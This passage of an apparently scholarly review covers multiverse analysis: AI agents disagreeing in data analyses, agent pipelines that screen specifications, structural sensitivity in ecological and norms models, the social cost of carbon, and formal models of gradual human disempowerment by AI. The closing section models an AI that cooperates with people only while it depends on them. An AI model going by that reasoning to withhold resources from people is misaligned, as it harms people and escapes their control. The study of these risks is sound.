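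Miao and colleagues calculated the *m*-value for the immigration analyses done by people, using 4,392 specifications that agents had tried and an AI reviewer had passed. If people had chosen at random from that set, 5 percent of their analyses would have had an *m*-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. They see this as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human specifications used methods that didn't appear in the agents' set, so some human results may look extreme only because the agents explored too little.

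### When one choice explains the disagreement

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) provides direct evidence that agents explore less than people. Gao and Xiao repeated the Menkveld experiment with 150 agents, 100 running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses using ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market.

One hypothesis concerned whether trading volume had changed. The 90 agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6.1 percent a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6 percent. The choice of measure alone explained 95 percent of the variance in the estimates. Both answers can be true because the two groups were answering different questions, and the share price rose over the period. For the other five hypotheses, the most influential choice explained between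 14 and 88 percent of the variance.

All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58 percent of Menkveld's human teams calculated relative changes from one period to the next. The agents' choice may be partly due to the instructions, which called for an average change per year.

The two models also tended to choose different methods. To test how efficient the market is, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents measured whether successive price changes are correlated, while every Opus agent compared how much prices vary over short and long periods. In a further check of 35 agents running OpenAI models, 34 counted shares to measure volume. Someone who used only those agents would have seen hardly any disagreement about volume and might have called the result robust.

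After the agents reviewed one another's reports, 42 percent changed a measure, but the spread of the estimates stayed almost the same. When the agents read the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80 to 99 percent among those that settled on the same type of measure. Much of this convergence was imitation. When measuring volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is therefore poor evidence that they found the best option.

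Gao and Xiao cite several independent experiments with similar findings. One of them, *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), ran each prompt ten times per model and setting to see whether the conclusions changed.

### A pipeline that lists and screens the options

Most of the 150 agents rediscovered options that others had already found. Gao and Xiao therefore built a second system in which one agent lists the options and others check them. For each published paper, it works as follows:

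1. An agent reproduces the published estimate from the authors' data and code.
2. Another agent lists the analytical choices and the options at each. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A validation agent rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, using criteria based on those of Simonsohn and colleagues. It also selects the four to eight choices that seem to matter most and fixes the significance test before any agent has seen an alternative estimate.
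4. An implementation agent writes a program that runs the combinations.
5. A review agent checks the program and can block the results until someone fixes the errors.
6. Two more agents compare the results with what the paper says about its choices and write the report.

No agent checks its own work. People choose the papers, approve the claim under test and read the final reports. Across ten papers, the review agents found five errors serious enough to block the results and 41 other major ones. In one case, an agent's flawed design let the real effect leak into a placebo test, which should show no effect. The ten assessments cost $553 in total.

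The system reports two shares for each claim. The same-sign share is the fraction of specifications in which the effect has the published direction. The survival share counts only those that are also significant at the 5 percent level under the test fixed in step 3. These are the results for the main claim of each paper, which Gao and Xiao keep anonymous:

| Paper | Specifications | Same sign | Survival |
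|---|---|---|---|
| D | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| F | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |

A low survival share can mean different things. In paper C, the direction of the effect rarely changes and the typical effect is slightly larger than the published one, but it fails the significance test. The policy applied to whole areas, but the published margin of error was calculated as if the policy applied to smaller units, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. In paper E, most specifications give an effect in the opposite direction, because the published effect came entirely from comparisons with units that the policy had already affected.

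A high share of surviving specifications can also mislead. In paper J, 91 specifications survive, but 90 of them also show an "effect" before the action that supposedly caused it, a problem that counting specifications could not have revealed.

The shares also depend on which model does the screening. Gao and Xiao had an OpenAI model repeat the whole procedure, and its overall verdict matched the first model's on six of the ten papers. The two models gave the same rating to 66 percent of the options that both had listed. For paper H, the second model chose a different significance test, which raised survival from 0 to 38 percent. For paper I, it did not propose a control for diverging trends that the first model had included in every specification, and this omission raised survival from 10 to 46 percent.

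Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, have since applied a similar pipeline to 324 papers that use natural experiments, which are events such as a new trading rule that affect some firms and not others. This time a specification counted as supporting a claim if its estimate had the published sign and was significant at the looser 10 percent level. On average, 68 percent of the specifications had the published sign and 25 percent supported the claim.

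Those low numbers partly reflect difficulties with reproduction, as well as analytical choices. The agents had to rebuild the data for most of the papers, and they reproduced only 42 percent of the main estimates. Support averaged 41 percent for the claims they could reproduce and 14 percent for the others. The reproduced claims whose original specification was identifiable are more informative. For these, the original specification still supported the claim in 81 percent of cases under the pipeline's significance test. Average support fell to 64 percent for specifications that differed from the original in one choice and 47 percent for those that differed in three or more.

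For 16 percent of the claims that predicted a direction, changing a single choice could reduce the share of specifications supporting the claim from at least half to no more than a tenth. Authors did not discuss 42 percent of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claim.

### Choices that a prepared list misses

The pipeline's agents write their list before running the alternatives. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead starts from finished analyses. It uses language models to read the code and written report of each analysis, extract every decision and group the decisions into choices and options, and a person settles the doubtful cases.

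Balaji and colleagues had a good reason to avoid a prepared list. Bertran and colleagues had sorted their agents' decisions into 21 fixed categories. Balaji and colleagues report that in 207 of the red-card analyses, 33 percent of the 1,120 extracted decisions fitted none of these categories. Some of those decisions may be trivial, so this doesn't mean that a third of the uncertainty was missing, but nobody could have checked their influence from the categories alone.

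From the written reports alone, the system could recover only about 64 percent of the decisions in the AI agents' code and about 53 percent of those in the human teams' code.

The system identified 317 choices in 204 AI and 19 human analyses. Most came up too rarely to matter much. To find the important ones, Balaji and colleagues looked for choices that at least a quarter of the analyses faced and on which those analyses split. They measured the split by the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses taking each option, and set a threshold of 1.5. The effective number is 2 when the analyses divide evenly between two options and about 1.1 when 95 percent take the same one. Seventeen choices passed both tests.

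Their rule for grouping options would also help with formal models. Two options belong to separate choices if one competent analyst could use both in the same analysis. Otherwise, they are rival options at one choice. In the toy model of delegation, the regulator and the insurers were rival options, which gave twelve specifications. But a society can have both, and treating them as separate choices gives sixteen specifications. People still lose control within 50 years in only two of them, so regrouping the options lowers the disempowerment share from 17 to 12.5 percent.

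### From analysing data to building models

All of these experiments gave the analysts a dataset and a hypothesis, which narrowed their choices. They don't show how much independent theorists would differ if each turned the gradual disempowerment argument into equations.

A search of arXiv in December 2026 found no experiment in which several teams or agents built formal models of the same question. A single search could easily have missed one, particularly in epidemiology or climate science, where researchers often compare models from different groups. The two smallpox models can't replace such an experiment because they differ in more than their structure.

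Theorists would probably differ more than data analysts do because they have fewer constraints, and their options would probably be harder to screen. When Gao and Xiao compared three AI models on four papers, the AI models agreed where statistics has a settled textbook answer and differed where several methods were defensible. Models of disempowerment involve questions with no textbook answer, such as how fast a government stops serving people it no longer needs.

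Missing options could bias the result in either direction. In the finance and management papers, every omission that Gao and Xiao noticed made a published claim look stronger. In a model of disempowerment, leaving out political resistance would tend to raise the share, and leaving out competitive pressure would tend to lower it.

Steering is the easiest of these problems to test because the experiment wouldn't need any data. An experimenter could give many agents Kulveit and colleagues' argument, tell half of them that people will probably lose control and the other half that institutions will probably adapt, and ask each agent for a formal model. Saving every draft would show whether the first group stops revising as soon as people lose control in the model, while the second keeps revising until it has added a regulator.

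## Studies that changed the structure of a model

Researchers in ecology, social simulation and climate economics have changed the equations or rules of existing models and checked how the conclusions changed. These studies are the closest precedents for a multiverse analysis of disempowerment models. Some compared a few hand-picked alternatives, one covered every curve consistent with the data, and one gathered the alternatives that other researchers had published.

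### Predators, prey and the shape of a curve

A predator-prey model tracks two populations that affect each other. In a standard version, *x* is the density of prey and *y* the density of predators:

- rate of change of *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*) − *f*(*x*) × *y*
- rate of change of *y* = *f*(*x*) × *y* − *m* × *y*

Prey multiply at rate *r* when they are scarce and stop increasing at *K*, the density the environment could support without predators. Predators die at rate *m*. The functional response, *f*(*x*), is how much one predator eats at prey density *x*. It rises with prey density and then levels off, because a predator needs time to handle each catch.

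The two populations can settle at constant levels (a stable equilibrium) or rise and fall in cycles. Enriching the environment, which means raising *K*, can turn a stable equilibrium into cycles. Biologists want to know how much enrichment this takes, but they don't know the exact formula for *f*. Fussmann and Blasius (2005) showed in *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure* that the amount depends critically on the formula, even when the candidate curves are nearly indistinguishable.

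A short calculation with the two equations above shows how large the effect can be. It uses three common formulas, with *r* = 1 and *m* = 0.1:

| Curve | *f*(*x*) | Eaten at *x* = 0.5 | Eaten at *x* = 1 | *K* at which the equilibrium becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holling | 3.05*x* / (1 + 2.68*x*) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Ivlev | 1 − exp(−2*x*) | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.99 × tanh(1.48*x*) | 0.62 | 0.89 | 10.1 |

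The curves differ by at most about 0.12 for prey densities from 0 to 5, on a scale where a well-fed predator eats about 1. With noisy feeding data, a biologist could easily fail to tell them apart. Yet the critical value of *K* differs by a factor of more than 20. At *K* = 5, the first two curves give cycles and the third gives a stable equilibrium.

The reason is the way each curve bends when prey are scarce. When the number of prey rises slightly, predators that are already starting to fill up eat a smaller fraction of them, so each prey animal is safer and the number rises further. Crowding among the prey counteracts this, but its effect weakens as *K* rises. The Holling curve bends from the start, whereas the hyperbolic tangent is almost straight near zero, so predators that follow the hyperbolic tangent keep small increases in check even in a very rich environment. Measurements of how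 much predators eat reveal the height of the curve much better than its bend.

This is structural sensitivity, introduced earlier with the toy model of delegation, in which two shapes for the pressure to delegate gave opposite conclusions. Wood and Thomas (1999), in *Super-sensitivity to structure in biological models*, had already warned that apparently tiny changes in a model's specification can alter its predictions in counter-intuitive ways. Varying the parameters may not reveal this sensitivity. For example, changing the two numbers in the Holling formula always gives another Holling curve, which bends from the start.

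Some conclusions stay the same when one curve is replaced by a similar one. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect* tests three similar formulas for the disadvantage that predators suffer when they are few. All three gave the same possible kinds of behaviour, in the same relative positions in parameter space. But with the other parameters fixed, even close curves could give considerably different results. Similarly, a model of AI delegation might support the claim that stronger competition makes a loss of control more likely, without reliably predicting whether it happens within 50 years.

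All these comparisons use short lists of curves picked by hand. One counterexample on such a list is enough to prove that a conclusion is fragile, but agreement among all the listed curves doesn't prove that it is robust, because a curve left off the list might reverse it. The fraction of listed curves that agree also has no particular meaning.

### Covering every curve in an error band

Adamson and Morozov (2020), in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*, replaced the short list with every curve that the evidence allows. There are infinitely many, so nobody can run them one by one. Their method gets around this as follows:

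1. Fit a curve to the data and draw a band around it as wide as the measurement error.
2. Write down what theory requires of the unknown curve. A feeding curve has to start at zero, rise and flatten out. The analyst also sets a limit on how sharply it can bend, since otherwise a curve could wiggle inside the band and have any slope at all.
3. Find the few numbers that determine whether the equilibrium is stable. These are the position of the equilibrium and the height and slope of each unknown curve at that point. Two curves that share these numbers give the same verdict, however much they differ elsewhere.
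4. For each combination of these numbers, check whether at least one admissible curve has them. The analyst does this by drawing the highest and lowest curves that could pass through the point with that slope and checking them against the band.
5. Work out whether the equilibrium is stable for each combination that passes.

Let *p* be the share of the admissible combinations that give a stable equilibrium. If someone draws two sets of functions independently, the chance that they disagree about stability is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This chance can't exceed one half, so Adamson and Morozov double it to get a scale from 0 to 1, which they call the degree of structural sensitivity:

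- Δ = 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Δ is 0 when all the functions agree and 1 when they split evenly, in which case the model provides no information about stability. It measures only disagreement, so *p* = 0.85 and *p* = 0.15 give the same value. The same formula gives 0.75 for the toy delegation model, in which two of the eight specifications end in disempowerment.

Adamson and Morozov tried the method on a food chain with a resource, a consumer and a top predator. They treated two functions as unknown: the growth rate of the resource and the feeding curve of the top predator. Each could differ from its fitted curve by up to a tenth of that curve's maximum. Δ was 0.5123, which means about 85 percent of the admissible combinations gave one result and 15 percent gave the other. Two combinations chosen at random would give different results about 26 percent of the time.

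They also measured how much each function contributed by varying it while holding the other fixed, then averaging over the fixed one. The feeding curve contributed 0.3260 and the growth rate 0.2148, so better data on feeding would help more. They then considered two hypothetical rounds of experiments that together narrowed the growth rate's band by 36 percent and the feeding curve's by 39 percent. The first round lowered Δ to 0.2397 and left the growth rate as the slightly larger source of disagreement (0.1472 against 0.1203). In the second round they therefore narrowed the growth rate's band by 24 percent and the feeding curve's by 19 percent, which lowered Δ to 0.2094.

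These experiments were invented, with known "true" functions. Each round also moved the centre of the band by fitting a new curve, so the fall in Δ doesn't come only from smaller errors. But the exercise shows that researchers can use structural analysis to decide what to measure next, as well as to judge robustness.

The method covers all admissible shapes of two functions but keeps the list of species and who eats whom fixed, so it cannot show the effect of adding a fourth species. In the toy model, it could cover every shape of the pressure to delegate, but not the effect of adding the regulator. It also needs an error band, which requires data that nobody has for much of a disempowerment model.

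Even when the search is exhaustive, the value of *p* also depends on how the analyst weights the combinations. Adamson and Morozov suggest giving equal weight to equal volumes of the local numbers when there is no better information, but they call the choice of weights an open question.

### Axelrod's norms model

In ecological models the disputed part is usually one curve, but an agent-based model, which simulates individuals who follow rules, can contain many more arbitrary choices. One well-known example models whether a group will keep enforcing a rule when its enforcers lose something by doing so, a problem close to human oversight of AI.

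The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the model in 1986. Twenty agents repeatedly get a chance to break a rule. An agent who breaks it gains 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. Each of the others may see the violation, with a probability that the program redraws for every opportunity. An agent who sees it can punish the offender, in which case the offender loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

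Each agent has two traits, boldness (how readily it breaks the rule) and vengefulness (how often it punishes). Every four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies of themselves, those well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Random mutations occasionally change the traits.

Axelrod concluded that the rule would usually collapse in this game, because agents lose points by punishing and can avoid that loss by leaving it to others. He then added metanorms, under which agents also punish anyone who saw a violation and let it pass. As before, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. He ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and the rule held every time. He concluded that metanorms can prevent violations if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

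Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions from Axelrod's description. They confirmed the collapse in the first game, then ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations the rule held in almost every run, as Axelrod had reported, but in the long run it usually collapsed. The starting conditions don't affect the long-run result, because mutations can take the group from any state to any other.

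The collapse begins when the rule succeeds. When boldness is very low, the only violations left are those that hardly anyone could see. An agent who sees one and does nothing is therefore unlikely to be caught. Punishing is no longer advantageous, so vengefulness declines, and after a while boldness becomes advantageous again.

Galan and Izquierdo also changed parts of the model one at a time:

| What changed | Axelrod's option | Alternative | Result with metanorms |
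|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 100 generations | 1,000,000 generations | The rule usually collapses |
| Mutation rate | 0.01 | 0.001 | It collapses much sooner, and recovery is rarer |
| Cost and penalty when punishing non-punishers | 2 and 9 | 0.2 and 0.9 | It collapses quickly and stays collapsed |
| Gain from breaking the rule | 3 | 10 | It holds in almost all runs |
| Which agents leave copies | Those well above average leave two | The winner of each random pairing leaves one | It collapses quickly and almost always |

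The third change is well justified. With Axelrod's numbers, an agent can gain at most 3 points per round from breaking the rule but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People who grumble at a colleague for being late to a meeting rarely grumble as much at those who didn't complain.

The fourth result is surprising because a greater temptation to break the rule makes the rule more secure. Agents then break it often enough to be seen, so the punishers keep punishing. Galan and Izquierdo found this only because a simplified mathematical version of the model suggested it, and they then confirmed it by simulation. A modeller who relied on intuition to decide which parameters to vary could easily have missed it.

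The last change replaces the most clearly arbitrary assumption. Axelrod's idea was that successful strategies spread, and many rules for copying agents fit it. Galan and Izquierdo tried three others, and the results varied substantially. All three add more random variation than Axelrod's rule, which makes it easier for vengefulness to drift downwards while nobody is breaking the norm. Axelrod's description also leaves open what happens when all the agents have the same score, and this detail alone can significantly alter the long-run results.

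Galan and Izquierdo answer the objection that a million generations is irrelevant to any real society by arguing that nobody knows how much real time a generation represents. They add that a claim about preventing collapse, rather than delaying it, is a claim about the long run. The objection also doesn't apply to the results with lower penalties or the different copying rule, because the collapse comes sooner in both cases. Galan and Izquierdo don't blame Axelrod for missing this, because the computing power they used didn't exist in 1986.

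They picked their alternatives by hand and changed one thing at a time. A multiverse analysis would run every combination of the options they tried. Leaving aside the length of the run, two mutation rates, two sets of penalties, two gains and four copying rules give 32 specifications, and they report results for seven. Those seven are enough to show that Axelrod's conclusion is fragile, but not enough to show whether, for example, the larger gain would still protect the rule if the copying rule also changed.

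### Errors and artefacts

Axelrod's program had no known bug, so the problem that the replication exposed should not be called an error. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) later distinguished errors from problems of this kind, which it calls artefacts.

An error is a mismatch between what the developers think the model is and what it is. A programmer might intend a rule to apply to all agents but write code that skips some of them. Rounding can cause a subtler error. On a standard computer, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero, so an agent that should act when its balance is exactly zero may never act.

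An artefact can occur in a program that does exactly what its developers intended. Galán and colleagues distinguish core assumptions, which the developers consider important to the question, from accessory assumptions, which they add only because the program won't run without them. An artefact is a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption the developers thought was harmless. For example, a modeller may divide a simulated city into square cells and get a striking pattern that disappears with hexagonal ones. Once the modeller knows that the square cells cause the pattern, it is no longer an artefact, because an artefact requires a mistaken belief about its cause.

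The classification also locates the problems by dividing the work of modelling into four roles, which one person may combine:

| Role | Task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thematician | Describes the system in words | Errors, if the modeller misunderstands the description |
| Modeller | Turns the words into a formal model | Artefacts, from details that the words left open |
| Computer scientist | Adapts the formal model so that a computer can run it | Artefacts and errors, for example from rounding or random numbers |
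| Programmer | Writes the code | Errors |

Kulveit and colleagues have described gradual disempowerment conceptually, which is the domain expert's part of building a model. Most of the risk of artefacts comes at the next step, when a modeller has to choose the functional forms that their argument leaves open.

Political resistance is harder to classify. A modeller who omits it as an unimportant detail may create an artefact. But if the verbal argument rules out effective resistance, the omission is a core assumption, and the dispute is about whether the argument describes the world correctly. Jedlička's criticism is of this second kind. Running more versions of the model can show how much the result depends on resistance, but not how much resistance to expect.

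A multiverse analysis is well suited to finding artefacts if the accessory assumption behind them is on the list of choices. It is much worse at finding errors, because the specifications usually share most of their code. A bug in the shared part affects all of them and may even make them agree. Finding such a bug requires rewriting the program from its description, as Galan and Izquierdo did. The 2009 classification leaves out mistakes in interpreting the output, such as drawing a long-run conclusion from 100 generations, which can be remedied with more and longer runs.

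### Varying numbers and rules together

Most methods of sensitivity analysis are for numerical parameters, such as a mutation rate that can vary smoothly from 0.001 to 0.01. But a model also contains rules, and two rules for copying agents have no intermediate values between them. Borgonovo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, proposed a protocol that treats parameters and rules together.

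The analyst first charts all the elements of the model, including rules and the order of events as well as numbers. The next step is to state the purpose of the analysis, which may be to learn whether a result is robust, which elements matter most, how they interact or in which direction each one moves the outcome. The method follows from the purpose. For the first three, the analyst gives each element a base option and an alternative and runs the combinations, with repeated runs where the model involves chance. The total change in the outcome then splits into a part for each element alone and a part for each combination. With two elements, A and B:

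- effect of A = outcome with only A changed − base outcome
- effect of B = outcome with only B changed − base outcome
- interaction = outcome with both changed − base outcome − effect of A − effect of B

The protocol uses plots to find the direction of an element's effect. Each plot shows how the outcome changes as one element changes, with a separate line for each setting of the other elements. If some lines rise and others fall, the element has no single direction of effect.

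Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate the protocol with the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of decisions in organisations. In the model, problems, solutions, people and occasions for decisions drift through an organisation, and what gets decided depends on which of them happen to meet. Its elements include numbers, such as the effort a problem requires, and rules, such as who may take part in which decisions. An analysis that varied only the numbers would leave the organisation's structure unchanged.

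In the toy delegation model with proportional pressure, no regulator and *a* = 0.1, people review 0.5 percent of decisions after 50 years. Weakening the pressure raises this to 16 percent, adding the regulator raises it to 33 percent, and doing both raises it to 50 percent. The separate effects are about 16 and 33 percentage points and the interaction is only about 1 point, so the effects are almost additive.

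The interaction is much larger when the outcome is whether people lose control, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Either safeguard alone moves this outcome from 1 to 0, and adding the second has no further effect. The separate effects sum to −2, but the combined effect is −1, so the interaction is +1. Because this interaction is almost absent from the underlying quantity, an analyst should report both outcomes.

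The protocol varies elements jointly, which Galan and Izquierdo did not do, but the analyst still picks the options by hand. An element can look unimportant only because its alternative was too similar to the base option. Each new two-option element doubles the number of combinations, so ten such elements require 1,024 specifications, not counting repeated runs.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the value in today's money of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to decide how much a reduction in emissions is worth. Economists calculate it by joining a model of the climate to a model of the economy, and many groups have done this in different ways for decades. No experiment can check the answer, and in this respect the social cost of carbon is closer to disempowerment than the quantities in the hurricane and job-training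 studies are.

Most papers in this field take a simple model and change one or two parts. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) combined the results in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*. They screened 2,839 abstracts and found 147 studies, published between 2000 and 2020, with 1,823 estimates. For each estimate they recorded 31 features, including whether the model differed in any of nine structural ways from a reference model similar to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used climate-economy model.

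They also asked the authors of these studies what the literature was getting wrong. Of 176 authors, 68 replied and 48 completed the survey. Those 48 thought that the average published value was about $60 per tonne and that the best estimate was $142. They then divided the gap among its causes. The table gives the average contribution of each structural change:

| Structural change | What it adds to the model | Contribution to the gap |
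|---|---|---|
| Earth system | A better account of warming and the carbon cycle | +$3 |
| Climate tipping points | Thresholds beyond which changes in the climate reinforce themselves | +$7 |
| Damage tipping points | Abrupt jumps in the harm done | +$8 |
| Persistent damage | Harm that slows later economic growth | +$8 |
| Limited substitutability | Loss of nature that more consumer goods can't make up for | +$13 |
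| Distributional weights | A lost dollar counts for more if the loser is poor | +$6 |
| Epstein–Zin preferences | Separate settings for dislike of risk and for impatience | +$4 |
| Model uncertainty | Extra caution when nobody knows which model is right | +$3 |
| Learning | Later policies that use new knowledge | −$1 |

Most of the remaining gap came from the damage formula and the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one.

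The published estimates provide a separate check on these opinions. Many papers report a result with and without a structural change, so Moore and colleagues could compare the two results within each paper. Better Earth system models, damage tipping points, limited substitutability and persistent damage each raised the estimate by roughly half. Distributional weights more than doubled it on average, and learning tended to lower it. The discount rate was the largest single source of variation, at 25 percent of the explained variance. Together with the other parameters that economists usually argue about, it accounted for only about a third, and structural choices accounted for most of the rest.

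Published estimates rarely used the model structures that their own authors preferred. Moore and colleagues converted the survey answers into a probability that a good model would include each change, and the average for each change was between 0.58 and 0.69. The share of published estimates that included each change ranged from 0.02 for climate tipping points and model uncertainty to 0.23 for better Earth system models. A simple count of published results would therefore mostly reflect the old reference structure.

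To correct for this, Moore and colleagues re-weighted the estimates with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts the published estimates into groups by features such as whether the discount rate is above some value. They drew about 1,800 combinations of structure and discount rate according to the experts' views, ran each combination through 403 trees, and collected the published estimates from the groups where it ended up. This gives more weight to estimates from models that resemble what the experts wanted.

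The re-weighting raised the mean from $132 to $283 per tonne and the median from $39 to $185. The middle 90 percent of the new distribution runs from $32 to $874. Structure explains only part of the increase, because the re-weighting also favoured lower discount rates, recent papers and models that include more kinds of harm and uncertainty. With everything else held equal, moving from none of the nine structural changes to all of them roughly doubled the mean, from $186 to $367.

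The method of combining the evidence matters about as much. When Moore and colleagues applied a regression to the same literature instead of the random forest, the mean was $633 rather than $283. They prefer the random forest because the regression captures interactions and uncertain parameters less well. That is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the $283 would not know how much the estimate depends on this choice.

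The experts' judgment is also open to question. They put the published average at $60, less than half the actual $132, and their own best estimate of $142 is close to the true average. Moore and colleagues suggest that the experts misjudged the average but were right about the proportional correction, since the corrections roughly double the figure under both methods. That is possible, but it means trusting the experts about the correction when they were badly wrong about the average. Many of them may also have developed the structural changes they were asked to rate, and people tend to think their own additions improve a model.

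The 1,823 estimates are a sample of what researchers chose to publish and don't cover every combination of the nine changes. Where a combination is missing, the random forest averages over the nearest published models and can't show how the changes would interact. If persistent damage and tipping points made each other much worse, but nobody had modelled them together, the synthesis would not reflect it. Someone who builds a multiverse from scratch can run the missing combinations.

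Re-weighting could still help in a multiverse of disempowerment models, because there too the most numerous specifications need not be the most credible. Moore and colleagues handled part of this problem by giving each paper equal weight, so a paper with 100 estimates counted no more than a paper with one. A similar rule could stop a modeller from raising the disempowerment share by listing ten variants of a favourite equation. The expert survey would be harder to copy, because it depended on a large body of models whose authors could compare them, and the formal literature on AI delegation is still small.

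## What formal models of AI delegation assume and conclude

Each published formal model of AI delegation covers one part of the gradual disempowerment argument. One tracks the skill of a single person who relies on AI. Others describe a bargain between people and AI systems over resources, a race between two developers, a manager who pays for human control, and institutions that lose the capacity to govern. The models' equations are useful because they show which modelling choices change the conclusion. Counting how many models end badly would mean little, because each defines a bad outcome differently.

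### Practice and skill

People who hand tasks to an AI system get less practice at those tasks. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled what happens when people also decide how much to delegate by comparing the AI's results with their own. A person's skill, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect performance, and *p* is the share of tasks the person delegates:

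- rate of change of *s* = *s* × (1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) − *D* × *p* × *s*]
- rate of change of *p* = *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

*A* is the AI's skill, *D* is how fast unused skill decays, and *k* is how quickly people change their habits. In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lowers it. In the second, (1 − *s*)² measures the errors in the person's work and (1 − *A*)² measures the errors in the AI's. People therefore delegate more as long as the AI does better. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

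The model has two stable end states. In one, the person has full skill and delegates nothing. In the other, the person has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a saddle, a balance point that almost any small disturbance upsets. At the saddle, *s* equals *A*, and the share of delegated tasks is:

- *p* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − *A* + *D* × *A*)

With AI skill 0.5 and decay 2, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third.

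Suppose two people both have skill 0.5, the same as the AI, but one delegates 30 percent of tasks and the other 40 percent. For the first person, the bracket in the skill equation is 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05, so skill rises, the AI looks worse by comparison, and the person delegates less and less. For the second person, the bracket is −0.1, so skill falls, the AI looks better, and the person ends up delegating everything.

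This split disappears if a school or employer fixes the share of delegated tasks. Skill then settles at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + *D* × *p*) whatever its starting level, which is 0.54 for someone who delegates 30 percent of tasks and 0.43 for someone who delegates 40 percent. The two opposite end states therefore come from the assumption that people adjust their delegation to observed performance.

With a better AI, people can end up deskilled from more starting points. Huang and Vishnoi also proved that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse than they would have without it, even if it helped at first. The proof relies on the generous assumption that practice alone eventually makes everyone perfect. If the AI is perfect too (*A* = 1), everyone who starts with some delegation ends up deskilled. The same would happen if practice could only take people to a level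 below the AI's, because they would never have a reason to delegate less.

Huang and Vishnoi tried eight alternative specifications:

- AI quality that varies from task to task
- people who misjudge the AI's skill
- a different penalty for errors
- random variation in delegation
- several skills instead of one
- people who learn from the AI's output
- an AI that improves over time
- an AI whose output depends on its user's skill

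Although much of the evidence comes from simulations, the two end states persisted in every variant, except in an extreme case of the last one. In that case, the AI's work is only ever as good as its user's own, so people have no reason to change how much they delegate.

They varied these assumptions one at a time, and they studied three possible remedies in the same way. A short calculation with their equations shows what this can miss. One variant lets people learn from the AI's work, so that full delegation leaves them with some skill. One remedy adds a cost, *L*, to delegating, which reduces the bracket in the second equation by *L*. Full delegation then remains stable only if (1 − *s*)² is greater than (1 − *A*)² + *L*. With *A* = 0.5, *D* = 2, learning as strong as decay, and *L* = 0.5:

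| Change to the model | Skill under full delegation | (1 − *s*)² | (1 − *A*)² + *L* | Is full delegation stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Learning from the AI | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Cost of delegating | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 | No |

Either change alone leaves both end states in place, but together they leave only the one with full skill.

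The choice of parameter values can also hide the effect of a structural change. Huang and Vishnoi illustrated error penalties with powers other than the square at an AI skill of 0.5, which is the only value at which the power doesn't affect the saddle's position. At an AI skill of 0.8, replacing the square with a cube lowers delegation at the saddle from 11 to 3 percent.

### Bargaining over resources

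Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turned a version of this claim into a bargaining model. People and an AI population divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and their payoff is:

- 1 − e^(−*g* × *x*)

Here *g* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *g* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. With AI, people reach this pre-AI baseline again when *x* = 1/*g*. For example, if AI makes resources four times as productive, people need a quarter of them to be as well off as before.

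The AI's output is *K* × (1 − *x*), where *K* is its capability, as long as people get at least the share *m* needed to sustain their labour and institutions. Otherwise, its output is a fraction *i* of that, where *i* is the AI's independence from people, from 0 (it can produce nothing without them) to 1 (it doesn't need them).

An AI that doesn't care about people compares *K* × (1 − *x*), its output with their cooperation, with *K* × *i*, its output if it keeps everything and does without them. It gains from cooperating only if *x* is below 1 − *i*. People gain only if *x* is above 1/*g*. Exchange alone can therefore leave both sides better off only if:

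- *i* < 1 − (the larger of *m* and 1/*g*)

With *g* = 4 and *m* no larger than a quarter, independence must stay below 0.75. At an independence of 0.6, the AI would give people as much as 40 percent of the resources for their cooperation, which is more than they need. At 0.8, it would give them at most 20 percent, which is too little.

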